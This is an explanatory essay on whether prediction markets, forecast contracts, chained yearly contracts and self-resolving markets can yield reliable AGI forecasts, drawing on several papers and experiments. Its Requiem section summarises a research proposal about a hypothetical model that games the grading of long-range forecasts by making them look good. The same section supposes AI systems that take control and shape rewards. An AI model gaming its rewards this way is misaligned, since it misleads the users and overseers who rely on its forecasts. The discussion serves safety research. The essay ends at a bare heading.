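Disagreement matters even more for a sliding contract. In the AGI by 2040 example, suppose the crowd gives a 30% chance and the trader believes 60%. A contract on AGI itself would be worth 60 cents to her if she could wait for the result. The value to her of a sliding contract on the crowd's forecast depends on how far she expects the crowd to have moved towards 60% by the reading date.

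If she expects the forecast to close a quarter of the gap, the contract is worth 30 + ¼ × 30 = 37.5 cents to her. If she expects it to close the whole gap, the contract is worth 60 cents. If she expects it not to move, the contract is worth 30 cents and she gains nothing by trading at today's forecast, however sure she is about AGI.

How much of the gap she should expect to close depends on the evidence due before the reading date. Suppose researchers will run a public test next year, and everyone agrees that an AI system has an 80% chance of passing if AGI is coming by 2040 and a 40% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, the crowd would move from 30% to about 46% after a pass and to 12.5% after a failure. The crowd gives the system a 52% chance of passing, so it expects its forecast after the test to average 30%.

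The trader thinks AGI is more likely than the crowd does, so she also gives the pass a higher probability, 64%. She expects the crowd's forecast after the test to average 34%, so she would pay 34 cents. That would close only about 13% of the gap between the crowd's forecast and hers. Even after a pass, they would still disagree, with the crowd at 46% and the trader at 75%, because they interpret the test the same way but started from different priors.

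She could also be right about AGI while the crowd's forecast moves away from her view. Carlsmith suggests that people should generally expect to move towards the truth as evidence comes in. One commenter replied with the example of a boat on a river that may end in a waterfall. Each quiet mile is evidence against a waterfall, even if there is one at the end. Similarly, a crowd that assumed a constant rate of 10% a year would start at 75% for AGI by 2040 and, if AGI hadn't arrived, be below 10% with a year to go. If AGI arrived in that last year, anyone who had bought a new one-year forecast contract each year would have lost money on every contract until then.

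A trader can also profit from opinions she thinks are wrong. Suppose she puts the probability of AGI at 20% but expects an impressive product launch to raise the crowd's forecast from 30% to 45% just before the reading date. She would buy the contract at any price up to 45 cents. Her purchases would push the price up, and an observer might wrongly take this as a sign that well-informed people expect AGI sooner.

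According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026), people's AGI forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. It says that past changes in other people's forecasts give some idea of how forecasts may move soon, and treats this as a reason to update now. If enough forecasters did so, they would remove any predictable change, and the crowd forecast would behave more like a martingale. But Metaculus doesn't pay forecasters to correct each other's forecasts, so some predictable changes may remain.

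If the contract trades at 37.5 cents and the crowd's forecast is 30%, an observer can't tell what the traders believe about AGI. They might believe 60% and expect a quarter of the gap to close, believe 45% and expect half of it to close, or believe 37.5% and expect the crowd to catch up completely. They might also believe 20% and expect hype to raise the crowd's forecast. If the price equals the crowd's forecast, the traders may agree with the crowd, or they may disagree strongly but not expect it to change its mind.

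### Keynes's beauty contest

The economist John Maynard Keynes described the same problem in the stock market in 1936. He compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition who must choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, with the prize going to the entrant whose choice is closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant tries to guess which faces the others will choose, rather than choosing the ones she likes best, and she knows that the others are doing the same.

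Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, worked out how this affects a price when everyone is rational and has the same prior. Each trader has some public information and a private clue. A trader who wants to estimate the true value uses both. A trader who wants to guess the average opinion relies more on the public information, because she knows everyone else has seen it too.

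In their simplest version, the public information gives an estimate *y* of the true value. Each trader's clue is the true value plus a random error of her own. The public estimate has precision *a* and each clue has precision *b*, where precision is one divided by the variance, so a more reliable source has a higher precision. Each trader's best estimate is a weighted average of the two, with a weight of *b*/(*a* + *b*) on her own clue. Averaged over many traders, the random errors in the clues cancel out. The average opinion is therefore

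*a*/(*a* + *b*) × *y* + *b*/(*a* + *b*) × the true value.

A trader who tries to guess this average opinion doesn't know the true value, so she puts her own estimate of it into the formula. Her estimate gives her clue a weight of only *b*/(*a* + *b*), and the formula multiplies that weight by *b*/(*a* + *b*) again. The average of all the traders' guesses therefore gives the true value a weight of (*b*/(*a* + *b*))². After *k* rounds of guessing, the weight is (*b*/(*a* + *b*))^*k*, and the rest goes to the public estimate.

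Suppose that AGI will arrive in 2032, but the public evidence points to 2040. Each trader also has a private clue that is right on average. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that the date is an ordinary number with normally distributed errors and that nobody learns anything between rounds.

| Rounds (*k*) | Weight on private clues, *a* = *b* | Resulting date | Weight on private clues, *b* = 3*a* | Resulting date |
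|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2036 | 75% | 2034 |
| 2 | 25% | 2038 | 56% | 2035.5 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 2039 | 42% | 2036.6 |
| 5 | 3% | 2039.8 | 24% | 2038.1 |

One round gives the crowd's average forecast. Two rounds give the price of a contract on that forecast, if the traders have the same kind of information as the forecasters. With equally reliable sources, the crowd would forecast 2036 and the contract's price would imply 2038. The contract would be a worse guide to AGI than the forecast it pays on, even though nobody made a mistake or tried to manipulate anything.

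For AGI, the public information includes benchmark scores, well-known essays and the current Metaculus forecast. Private clues might include an engineer's experience of what fails inside a lab. Her evidence helps her predict the later forecast a great deal if it will be public by the reading date, but only a little if the forecasters still won't know it. The table assumes that nobody learns anything new, so it leaves out the case where her evidence becomes public.

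In Allen and colleagues' full model, traders can learn from past prices. Each group of traders buys the asset, sells it to the next group one period later and leaves the market. Because others buy and sell at random, prices only partly reflect what people know. Until the last round of trading, the price is on average further from the true value than the traders' average estimate, and it reacts more slowly when the true value changes. When the random trading is very heavy, traders learn almost nothing from prices and the simple formula applies again.

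AGI traders and forecasters also start with different priors. Golub and Morris (2020), in *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions*, studied people who repeatedly guess each other's guesses. If they share a prior, the guesses settle on the value they expected before anyone had private information. If they have different priors but agree on how likely each person is to see each piece of private information, the guesses settle on a weighted average of their original expectations, with the most weight on the people whose opinions matter most to the others. An AGI market with many rounds of guessing could therefore end up close to the prior view of a few well-known forecasters, whatever everyone else had learned since.

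Golub and Morris also found that optimism can build up when people expect others to be slightly more optimistic than themselves. Suppose every trader, except those already near the top, thinks the average other trader is slightly more optimistic about AGI than they are. A trader who believes 30% expects others to be at 35%, one at 35% expects 40%, and so on. With enough rounds of guessing, the price can end up close to the most optimistic estimate anyone holds. A single forecast contract held until the reading date adds only one round, so the price in this example would move by about five points. Traders who plan to sell before the reading date add more rounds, because they have to guess what the next buyer will expect.

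### How to read the price

A price of 40 cents is a fair estimate of the chance of AGI by 2040 if the contract pays on the forecasters' probability of AGI by then, the forecasters update without predictable errors, and any evidence the traders have will reach the forecasters before the reading date. Traders and forecasters also need roughly the same prior, or enough new evidence to outweigh the difference. When these conditions fail, the price is better read as an estimate of next year's crowd forecast. That can still help people whose plans depend on opinion, such as a company that wants to raise money for AI research next year.

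Listing the same contract with several reading dates would help observers judge whether its price follows AGI or only opinion about AGI. If traders share the crowd's prior and information, every contract should trade at the crowd's current forecast, apart from interest. Prices of 34 cents for a reading next year, 42 cents for one in five years and 50 cents for one in ten would suggest that traders disagree with the crowd and expect evidence to move its forecast slowly towards theirs. A high price for next year and lower prices for later dates would look more like a bet on hype. Observers could also look at a contract on AGI itself, although the long wait would distort its price in other ways.

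Supporters of forecast contracts have a good reply to the beauty-contest objection. People who trade ordinary long-dated contracts also care about resale. If someone buys "AGI by 2040" today and hopes to sell next year, her profit depends on what other people think next year, just as it would with a forecast contract.

But she can choose to keep the ordinary contract until it pays on AGI. Allen and colleagues compared traders who must leave early with traders who stay until the asset pays out, in a market with two rounds of trading. When all the traders stayed, the extra pull towards public information in the first round disappeared, at least in the limiting case of very heavy random trading. Part of it returned when some traders had to leave early. Allen and colleagues also cite simulations by Bacchetta and Van Wincoop, which suggest that the difference between short-term and long-term traders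 may not be very large in practice.

Holding an AGI contract until it resolves is expensive. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the trader who believes 60% would pay only about 35 cents for an ordinary contract without interest. If the crowd is at 30% and she expects it to close a quarter of the gap between its forecast and hers within a year, the forecast contract will pay her 37.5 cents on average, so she should pay up to about 36 cents today. Both prices are far below her 60%. The forecast contract is worth more to her than the ordinary one only if she expects the crowd to close at least a fifth of the gap. If the platform pays 4% interest on ordinary contracts, she could pay much closer to 60 cents for one, and the forecast contract would be worth less to her unless she expected the crowd to close almost all of the gap within the year.

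## Can a chain of yearly contracts bring the final answer forward?

A contract on next year's forecast pays soon, but it never pays on AGI itself. Supporters of chains want early payouts that are still tied to AGI's arrival. In a chain, each yearly contract pays according to the price of the next one, and the last pays according to whether AGI has arrived, so nobody has to hold a contract for more than a year.

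A chain for AGI by the end of 2031 could have five contracts, or links. The 2027 link opens at the start of 2027. A year later, it pays the opening price of the 2028 link. The 2028 link pays the opening price of the 2029 link, and so on. The 2031 link pays $1 if AGI has arrived by the end of that year and nothing otherwise. If AGI arrives early, whichever link is open pays $1 and the chain ends.

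### From nuclear war to faster-than-light travel

Forecasters have suggested chains for several distant questions, such as whether there will be a nuclear war by 2100. An organiser could ask people today what probability others will give in five years, or what people in five years will expect others to say five years after that. This turns a question that lasts most of a century into a series of five-year ones. The idea may have come from Ozzie Gooen, who has proposed many ways to improve forecasting, or from someone in his circle.

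In the 2021 Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander applies the method to whether the US economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Doubling your money over eighty years is a return of only about 0.9% a year, so he assumes that nobody will leave money in a market for more than five years. A market that opens in 2095 would pay on the answer, one that opens in 2090 would pay on the 2095 market's price, and so on back to the present. Alexander argues that people in five years will know at least as much as people do now, so predicting their forecast amounts to predicting the truth. Like a single forecast contract, this depends on traders and later forecasters having similar priors and information, but in a chain that must hold at every link.

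Jonathan Mann's *Iterative Prediction Markets* starts with a bet on whether anyone will discover faster-than-light travel before 2030. "No" looks safe, but a trader who bought it at 90 cents with six and a half years to go would earn only about 1.5% a year. Mann suggests opening a market each year that pays out based on the price of the next year's market. A platform's software could also create these markets automatically, as often as every thirty days.

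Mann's links, though, pay according to whether the next market leans towards Yes or No thirty days after it opens, rather than paying the next link's price. A reader objected with the example of a final market that pays if a die rolled in 2030 comes up six. Its price should be about 17 cents, which leans No. Every earlier link should therefore trade near zero, and nobody could learn from those prices that the chance is one in six.

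The same thing could happen with AGI. Suppose the chance of AGI is 40% today, and next year's news has a one-in-three chance of raising it to 60% and will otherwise lower it to 30%. A link that pays $1 if the next market is above 50 cents is worth 33 cents. The link before it pays only if that 33-cent link rises above 50 cents, so it is worth almost nothing. Mann replied that he did mean traders to bet on the direction of the next market, and that an organiser could set a threshold other than 50%. The closest existing example he could name was a question on which Republican candidate would lead prediction markets at the end of 2023.

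A link that pays the next link's price avoids this problem. But the same reader asked whether the price for faster-than-light travel would then just climb from 90% to 91%, 92% and eventually 100%. It might, and a trader who bought each link in turn would then earn the same 1.5% or so a year that Mann wanted to improve on, because splitting a long wait into short ones doesn't raise the return by itself.

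### A price that is wrong by twenty points

In an online exchange about AGI markets, one participant proposed solving the long wait with a chain of yearly markets, the last opening a year before AGI. (Nobody would know when to open it, so a real chain would need a fixed deadline.) A sceptic replied that the prices in five yearly markets could all be consistent and all be wrong. Someone who bought this year's contract to correct its price would receive next year's wrong price. She would be paid for being right only if she kept buying for all five years, so the chain would be no more accurate than a single five-year market.

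To test this with the chain for 2031, suppose the 2027 link opens at 40 cents, but the true chance of AGI by the end of 2031 is 60%. For simplicity, assume AGI can arrive only in the final year and no news comes before then. Money earns 4% a year elsewhere and nothing in the market. The table gives each link's opening price in cents, followed by its average payout, under three assumptions about what traders expect.

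| Link | Nobody expects a correction | The price rises by 4 cents a year | Everyone expects the last link to be priced well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40 → 40 | 40 → 44 | 49.3 → 51.3 |
| 2028 | 40 → 40 | 44 → 48 | 51.3 → 53.3 |
| 2029 | 40 → 40 | 48 → 52 | 53.3 → 55.5 |
| 2030 | 40 → 40 | 52 → 56 | 55.5 → 57.7 |
| 2031 | 40 → 60 | 56 → 60 | 57.7 → 60 |

If nobody expects a correction, the sceptic is right about the first four links, because a buyer pays 40 cents, gets 40 cents back a year later and loses the interest. Buying every link in turn would still turn her 40 cents into 60 on average, but she would end up with about 70 if she kept the money in a safe investment until 2031 and bought only the last link. If buyers wait like this, the price stays wrong for four years, which doesn't help anyone who wanted a forecast in 2027.

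This case also requires traders to believe that in 2031 nobody will take an average return of 50% in a single year. Traders would more likely buy the last link until it costs 57.7 cents, where its average return is 4%. The 2030 link will then pay 57.7 cents, so it is worth 55.5 cents, and the same calculation for earlier years gives 49.3 cents for the 2027 link. Traders who each hold for one year therefore correct about nine of the twenty missing points four years before the last link opens. The rest of the error comes from the interest traders give up while their money is in the market. If the platform paid 4% on positions, the price would be 60 cents in every year.

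The participant who proposed the chain also described a market whose price corrects by a steady amount each year. In the table's middle column, buyers earn between 7% and 10% a year, well above 4%. But if traders could foresee those gains, they would buy at once, and the price would jump instead of rising steadily.

A trader in 2027 doesn't need to be sure that others will correct the price. Suppose she thinks the 2028 link will open either at 51.3 cents or still at 40. She should buy the 2027 link at 40 cents if she puts the chance of the higher price above about one in seven. But an equal chance of an equal fall in price would cancel her expected gain, even though she is right about AGI.

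A chain also doesn't remove the problem of collecting winnings after AGI. If buyers in 2031 pay less for the last link because they doubt their winnings will be useful, every earlier link will pay out based on that lower price. The 2027 price would then be too low, even though the people who traded that year would be paid while money was still useful.

### An ordinary market is already a chain

A trader can turn a chain back into an ordinary contract by spending each payout on the next link. She buys the 2027 link for 40 cents. If the 2028 link opens at 30 cents, she receives 30 cents, which is enough to buy it. She repeats this each year without adding or withdrawing money, and at the end of 2031 she gets $1 if AGI has arrived. An ordinary five-year contract bought for 40 cents would have paid the same.

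She can also turn an ordinary contract into the first link of a chain, by selling it after a year at the market price. If *p*₀ to *p*₄ are the prices at the start of each year and *X* is the final payout, then

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) + (*p*₃ − *p*₂) + (*p*₄ − *p*₃) + (*X* − *p*₄) = *X* − *p*₀.

The left side is what she makes from the five links, and the right side is what she makes from the ordinary contract. Astral Codex Ten raises this as an objection to chains, arguing that if people can sell whenever they like, a platform could run a single eighty-year market instead of a chain.

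That depends on finding a buyer, and in a thin market she may not find one. A link pays the next link's price automatically. This guaranteed exit is probably the chain's best feature, but it depends on that price being reliable. Someone who holds 2,000 of the 2027 links could buy a few hundred of the new 2028 links and raise their opening price by five cents. He would make an extra $100 on the old links and lose perhaps $10 on the new ones when the price fell back. Mann's thirty-day delay would give other traders time to respond, though Mann accepts that these markets are prone to manipulation.

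Trading costs also add up. If each new link costs one cent more than the settlement price, a trader who buys all five in turn pays five cents extra, compared with one cent on an ordinary contract.

Alexander defends chains by arguing that they can magnify small disagreements. If the market gives the US a 50% chance of staying ahead of China and an analyst knows the real figure is 52%, correcting the price earns her 4% over five years. He suggests letting her bet on which range the next market's price will fall in, such as 45–50% or 50–55%. If those two ranges cost 50 cents each and she gives the higher one a 70% chance, her expected return is 40%. But she loses her whole stake if the price slips from 52% to 49% just before the reading date.

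The next market would have ranges too, so the organiser would need to convert their prices into a single number. Alexander proposes averaging the ranges' midpoints, weighted by price. His lowest range is everything below 40%. If all the traders thought the chance was 10%, they would put all their money on that range, and the average would be its midpoint, 20%. More ranges would fix this but would spread the trading more thinly. Options on one ordinary market could magnify small disagreements in a similar way, without the chain.

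Alexander also considers what happens if people doubt that the platform will survive to run the 2095 market. He thinks this would reduce trading but wouldn't necessarily distort the price. That seems too hopeful, because if traders in 2090 don't believe the last market will ever pay, they have no financial reason to make their price reflect the answer, and every earlier market in the chain pays out based on that unreliable price.

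### The same chain for AI forecasters

In *Recursive forecasting*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research in April 2026, Arun proposes a chain for AI models instead of traders. Arun is worried about a model that cares only about training rewards that come soon after its answer.

Arun imagines such a model, Requiem, in August 2032. Its forecasts for the next week or two are excellent, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best human forecasters. When users ask about an election in November, it gives a more polished answer, which turns out to be less accurate than they had reason to expect. In training, its developers could check forecasts against events only up to about a month ahead. Another model graded the longer-range forecasts immediately, so Requiem learned to make them look good.

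The proposed remedy breaks the three-month forecast into monthly steps:

- On 7 August, the developers ask what Requiem will predict on 7 September about its own 7 October forecast.
- On 7 September, they ask what it will forecast on 7 October, and reward the August answer according to how well it matches.
- On 7 October, they ask who will win the election, and use the reply to reward the September answer.
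- On 7 November, they reward the October answer according to the result.

If Requiem can predict in August that it will make a mistake in September, it should also be able to spot the mistake in September, when it will have a reason to avoid it. So its best strategy at each step is to forecast the election result as well as it can. Arun would explain this reasoning to the model in the set-up.

The method closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train AI systems by comparing each prediction with the next one. Its update rule is

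*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the August forecast, *V*(*s*′) is the September forecast and *r* is any real-world reward between them, which is zero until the election. The discount rate *γ* is 1, so later rewards count in full. Before the election, the term in brackets is therefore the September forecast minus the August one, just as a trader's gain on a link is the next price minus the price she paid. *α* sets the size of each update. If August's forecast was 40%, September's was 50% and *α* is 0.1, training moves the August forecast to 41%.

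Basic temporal-difference learning needs repetition, because a final result changes the last forecast first and reaches earlier ones only over later runs. Developers could run three-month chains on thousands of questions, but a chain on AGI would end only once. Arun's proposal depends less on repetition, since it aims mainly to get a model to use skill it already has. Arun hopes the method would work fairly well even before any training. The model would have to believe that the developers would give it the promised rewards. If it thought the exercise was a test, it might go back to giving answers that look good. Arun reports no experiments, so it is still unknown whether real models would respond as the proposal assumes.

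### What the last reward has to rest on

The final reward must come from the real outcome. Otherwise, Requiem could answer 73% every month, match its own next forecast each time and collect every reward. This is the same problem as the sceptic's chain of consistent but wrong prices, except that no trader can profit at the end by correcting the forecasts.

The final reward is harder to guarantee when the question is about powerful AI. If developers ask whether AI systems will take control from humans, the model may predict that those systems will hand out the last reward, and give whatever forecast they would favour. Arun would therefore mostly use chains for events that resolve well before any takeover. The final event could be an early warning, such as safeguards on AI systems starting to fail, instead of the takeover itself. The warning would have to come well before the takeover, or AI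 systems could still change the rewards soon after the last forecast.

Even an honestly given final reward can measure the wrong thing. Suppose developers ask which method of checking AI systems for hidden bad behaviour will work best, and they judge the methods on models deliberately made to misbehave. Requiem would gain by choosing a method that does well on those models, even if that method would miss the real problem. Similarly, if a chain of contracts ended with Metaculus' checklist for AGI, the earlier contracts would reflect a forecast about the checklist, whatever else people meant by AGI.

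The effect of an error also depends on where it enters the chain. If Requiem isn't good enough to forecast the election, the error enters at the final forecast, and the earlier steps pass it back without adding to it. The same is true if Requiem skews only the final forecast toward optimism. But if it skews every forecast upward, and each forecast accounts for the same bias in later ones, the error grows with each link.

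Arun notes that the growth depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, which penalises the squared error, the model would choose its forecast *p* to maximise

−(*p* − *q*)² + *bp*,

where *q* is the forecast it expects to make next and *b* is the strength of its preference for high numbers. The best choice is *p* = *q* + *b*/2. If *b*/2 is two percentage points, five links turn a true 60% into 70%. Under a logarithmic score, the bias grows exponentially, at least while the probability is low. With *b* at 0.2, a true 10% becomes 12.1% after one link and 24.5% after five. The lost interest in the traders' chain builds up in a similar way, which is how 60 cents became 49.3.

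Training should reduce this kind of bias, because an August forecast that is always two points above September's produces an error every time. A market isn't trained this way, but traders who noticed a predictable fall from one contract to the next could profit by betting on it.

Forecasts can also cause the events they describe. In another of Arun's examples, several AI labs ask a shared system whether their competitors will stay cautious over the next six months. It forecasts that competition will push most of them to speed up. Each lab reads this, decides that slowing down alone is too risky, and speeds up. The forecast is accurate and the system gets its reward, though a different forecast might also have come true. Any published forecast carries this risk. The risk grows if the model also acts in the world between forecasts, because it can then help bring about what it predicted.

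### Scoring a forecast for 2050 before 2050

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, propose a worldwide system to collect predictions from people and AI models, including some that nobody can check until 2050. They model its rewards on futures markets, where people trade contracts for the later delivery of goods such as oil or wheat. Futures traders put down a deposit, called margin, and the exchange adds gains to their accounts or takes out losses every day, without waiting for delivery.

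The proposed system would similarly score long-range predictions at intervals, using nearer indicators and the later consensus of other forecasters as temporary substitutes for the answer. Forecasters could also sell their positions early. If one prediction had clearly influenced another that later came true, the system could pass part of the reward back to the earlier forecaster. Nobody has yet tested this design or Arun's proposal.

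Margin would let a trader tie up less money than a chain does, but it exposes her to swings in opinion. Suppose she rightly puts AGI at 60% and buys at 40 cents with a ten-cent deposit. If the price falls to 30 cents before it recovers, the loss wipes out her deposit, and the exchange will close her position unless she adds more money. If she had bought a link in the chain at full price instead, she could have used the 30 cents it paid out to buy the next link and waited for the answer.

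Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. When an oil or wheat futures contract expires, its price has to match the price of the actual commodity, because otherwise traders could make an easy profit on the difference. A prediction about 2050 has no such anchor until then, so noise and sentiment may dominate its price. Zhang and colleagues propose creating an artificial anchor by rewarding forecasters according to how their answers relate to other people's, but they list the limits of long-range incentives among their open problems.

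## Can a market work if the answer is never observed?

Even a chain of yearly contracts has to end with one that pays on AGI itself. A self-resolving market has no such contract. It pays out based on its own participants' later forecasts, so traders could collect within weeks.

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market of this kind for questions whose answers come very late or never, such as how many people would have died without a health policy that a government adopted. They proved that, under certain assumptions, no forecaster gains by lying if everyone else forecasts honestly.

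### How the market pays

Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows and reports a probability. After each report, the market has a small fixed probability, *α*, of stopping. The last *k* forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone before them earns money for moving the market towards the last forecast and loses money for moving it away.

Suppose a forecaster finds the market at *p* and reports *q*, and the last forecast turns out to be *r*. Her payment is

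*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

A forecaster receives the score of her own forecast minus the score of the forecast she replaced. Measured against a later forecast *r*, a forecast of *q* scores *r* ln *q* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*). This score is the negative cross-entropy between the two forecasts, and it is highest when *q* equals *r*.

Suppose a trader thinks AGI by 2040 has a 60% chance, and the market is at 40%. She reports 60%, and the organiser pays $100 for each unit of score.

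| Last forecast | Her payment |
|---|---|
| 70% | $16.22 |
| 60% | $8.11 |
| 50% | $0 |
| 40% | −$8.11 |

An ordinary market with the same kind of scoring would pay her $40.55 if AGI arrived by 2040 and charge her the same amount if it didn't. If the true chance is 60%, she would make $8.11 on average, the same amount she would get straight away from a last forecast of 60%. If she expects the last forecast to be 60%, she would earn the most by reporting 60%. Reporting 50% would earn her $6.10, and reporting 80% would lose her $2.36.

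The organiser could also let people trade contracts instead of reporting probabilities. Each Yes contract would then be a forecast contract that pays the market's own last forecast in cents, for example 60 cents if that forecast was 60%.

### Why the last forecast could stand in for the truth

The organiser pays a forecaster for predicting the last forecast, but wants to know how likely she thinks the event is. If everyone is honest, her best prediction of the last forecast is her own probability for the event, as it was with a forecast contract, because the last forecaster will have seen her report and everyone else's.

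But because he sees her report, she may be able to mislead him. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and a market that starts at 50%. The first forecaster sees a private clue that puts her at either 49% or 99%. The second has a clue so weak that it hardly matters. If the first forecaster's clue puts her at 49% and she reports that, the second will also end up near 49%, and at $100 a unit she will make about two cents. If she reports 99% instead, he will believe her and report about 99% too, and she will make about $64.

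To prevent this, the market scores a forecaster only against someone at least *k* places later. By then *k* other people have added their own clues, which outweigh a single false report. Let Δ be the gap between the last forecast she expects after a lie and her honest estimate of the event. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that Δ can't be larger than

¼ × [(1 − *η*)/*η* − *η*/(1 − *η*)] × (1 − *δ*)^*k*.

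Here *η* is the lowest probability of any clue, whether or not the event will happen. The term 1 − *δ* measures how similar the clues look in those two cases. It would be 1 if the clues carried no information, and is smaller when they are more informative.

Suppose each forecaster has a clue that points to either Yes or No. The table shows how many later forecasters would guarantee that, if one forecaster lies, the last forecast she expects is still within one percentage point of her honest estimate.

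| How often each clue is right | Later forecasters needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 70% | 45 |
| 60% | 149 |
| 55% | 461 |

If *k* is large enough, a forecaster earns strictly more by being honest than by telling any lie. How large *k* must be depends partly on how much the forecaster's possible clues differ. If the organiser doesn't know this, they can choose *k* so that a forecaster gains at most some small amount by lying.

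No forecaster knows whether she will be among the last *k*, so everyone has a reason to be accurate. Suppose the clues are right 70% of the time, so *k* is 45, and the organiser wants to score about 200 people. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest stopping with probability 1/(200 + 45), or about 0.4%, after each report. Each forecaster would then have an 83% chance of being scored and a 17% chance of getting the flat fee.

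The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, don't mind risk and start from the same prior, and that they all know this about each other. Different clues must also lead to different forecasts, so that later forecasters can work out from each report what its author saw. Given the outcome, each person's clue must be independent of the others'. Finally, every clue must carry some minimum amount of information, and none may carry too much. Only this last assumption goes beyond those usually made for ordinary prediction markets.

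### Everyone can also repeat the same number

Honest reporting isn't the only stable outcome. If each forecaster expects everyone later to report 40%, each does best by reporting 40% too. The trader who believes 60% would lose $8.11 by reporting 60%.

Many earlier schemes for questions without answers pay people simply for agreeing, which rewards them for all repeating the same number. Here, a forecaster who repeats the previous number earns nothing because she hasn't improved on it. If everyone repeats the same number, only the first forecaster can earn anything, by moving the market to that number from its starting point. Forecasters earn more on average by being honest, so they have a reason to prefer the honest outcome.

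Forecasters may be less inclined to make their own estimates if the research takes a lot of work. A forecaster who would have to study AI progress for a day to earn an expected $8 might rather copy the last number and earn nothing. The model leaves out this effort, which Srinivasan and colleagues list as a subject for further work.

The organiser could pay people sooner by scoring each one against whoever reports a fixed number of places later, instead of waiting for the market to stop. But if that number is even, forecasters could take turns reporting 0% and 100%. Each would completely reverse the previous forecast and match the one used to score her, so the organiser would owe her an infinite amount under the scoring formula. Scoring everyone against the same final forecast prevents this and limits what the organiser can lose.

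### Experiments on predicting other forecasters

Srinivasan and colleagues ran no experiments on their market. The best evidence comes from a simpler method, reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more the closer they come to another group's forecasts. The danger is that forecasters could agree without doing careful work. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, none of them could win by changing their answer alone. But if the others know that one forecaster will do the careful work, they can win only by doing it too.

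Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people from an online research panel. The participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. All ten questions had answers in less than four weeks.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group, of 423 people, could win prizes for accuracy under Brier scoring. Another 428 could win the same prizes by coming close to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The remaining 433 entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions.

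Lower numbers in the table mean smaller errors. The first column of results uses only each person's median forecast, and the second uses all five points each person gave on their probability distribution.

| Group | Typical error, median forecast | Typical error, full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

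On median forecasts, the reciprocal and Brier groups were almost equally accurate, and the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.40). Both clearly beat the lottery group. On full distributions, the Brier group did somewhat better than the reciprocal group (*p* = 0.03). The Brier group spent about 41 minutes on the survey, and the reciprocal group about 44.

People will therefore work about as hard to match good forecasters as to match the truth, at least when the truth is less than a month away. But according to the main description of the experiment, the superforecasters were competing for prizes for accuracy against real events. The researchers told the reciprocal group that the panel's members were trying to match each other, but also that being as accurate as possible was the best way to win. A market on AGI in which every forecaster is trying to match another forecaster would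 have no such link to real events.

The second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen people with strong forecasting records. For two weeks, the teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how 13 policies or sets of policies would change the number if the government introduced them at once. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close her estimates were to the other team's median. The teams couldn't communicate with each other.

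The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 between their rankings for 2020. In their combined forecasts, a $20 billion prize for a vaccine ranked last, and a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first. The package was forecast to save more than 40,000 lives in 2020.

Nobody can check those estimates directly because the policies never took effect as described. Karger and colleagues instead compared them with later research. It supported the low ranking for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people more strongly than the high ranking for stay-at-home orders.

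The forecasters' bonuses depended on agreement, and they agreed closely about which policies would work best. Their forecasts of total deaths, however, could be checked, and they were much too low. For 2020, the combined median was about 280,000, but nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, with a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the US had already reported almost 317,000 deaths by the end of September.

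Most participants seem to have answered honestly. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something different, though only by about 15% on average. Some of the reasons people gave would matter in an AGI market. Four said they expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they had information the other team lacked.

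### Taking the question at face value

Traders who are only betting on each other may still have a reason to forecast AGI. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, suggest that the question itself gives them an obvious way to coordinate. Even if traders can't agree on a strategy in advance, they all read the same question, so each can expect the others to answer it as written and does the same.

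Their laboratory experiment compared self-resolving markets with ordinary ones and found that people could trade in very similar ways in both. A follow-up, *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020), compared pairs of markets that differed only in how they settled. Prices within these pairs moved together significantly more than prices in random pairs, and the two types of market were almost equally accurate on average.

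These results make it less likely that traders would settle on an arbitrary number. But an ordinary market can serve as a comparison only if its question is answered in time to pay the traders, so neither study could show what happens when the answer is decades away. Traders in an AGI market could also coordinate on the Metaculus forecast, an obvious number that would take much less work to copy than studying AI would. It would play the same role as the figure of 100 million in the pandemic example, which everyone finds with a quick search.

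### Who gets paid for undoing a manipulation?

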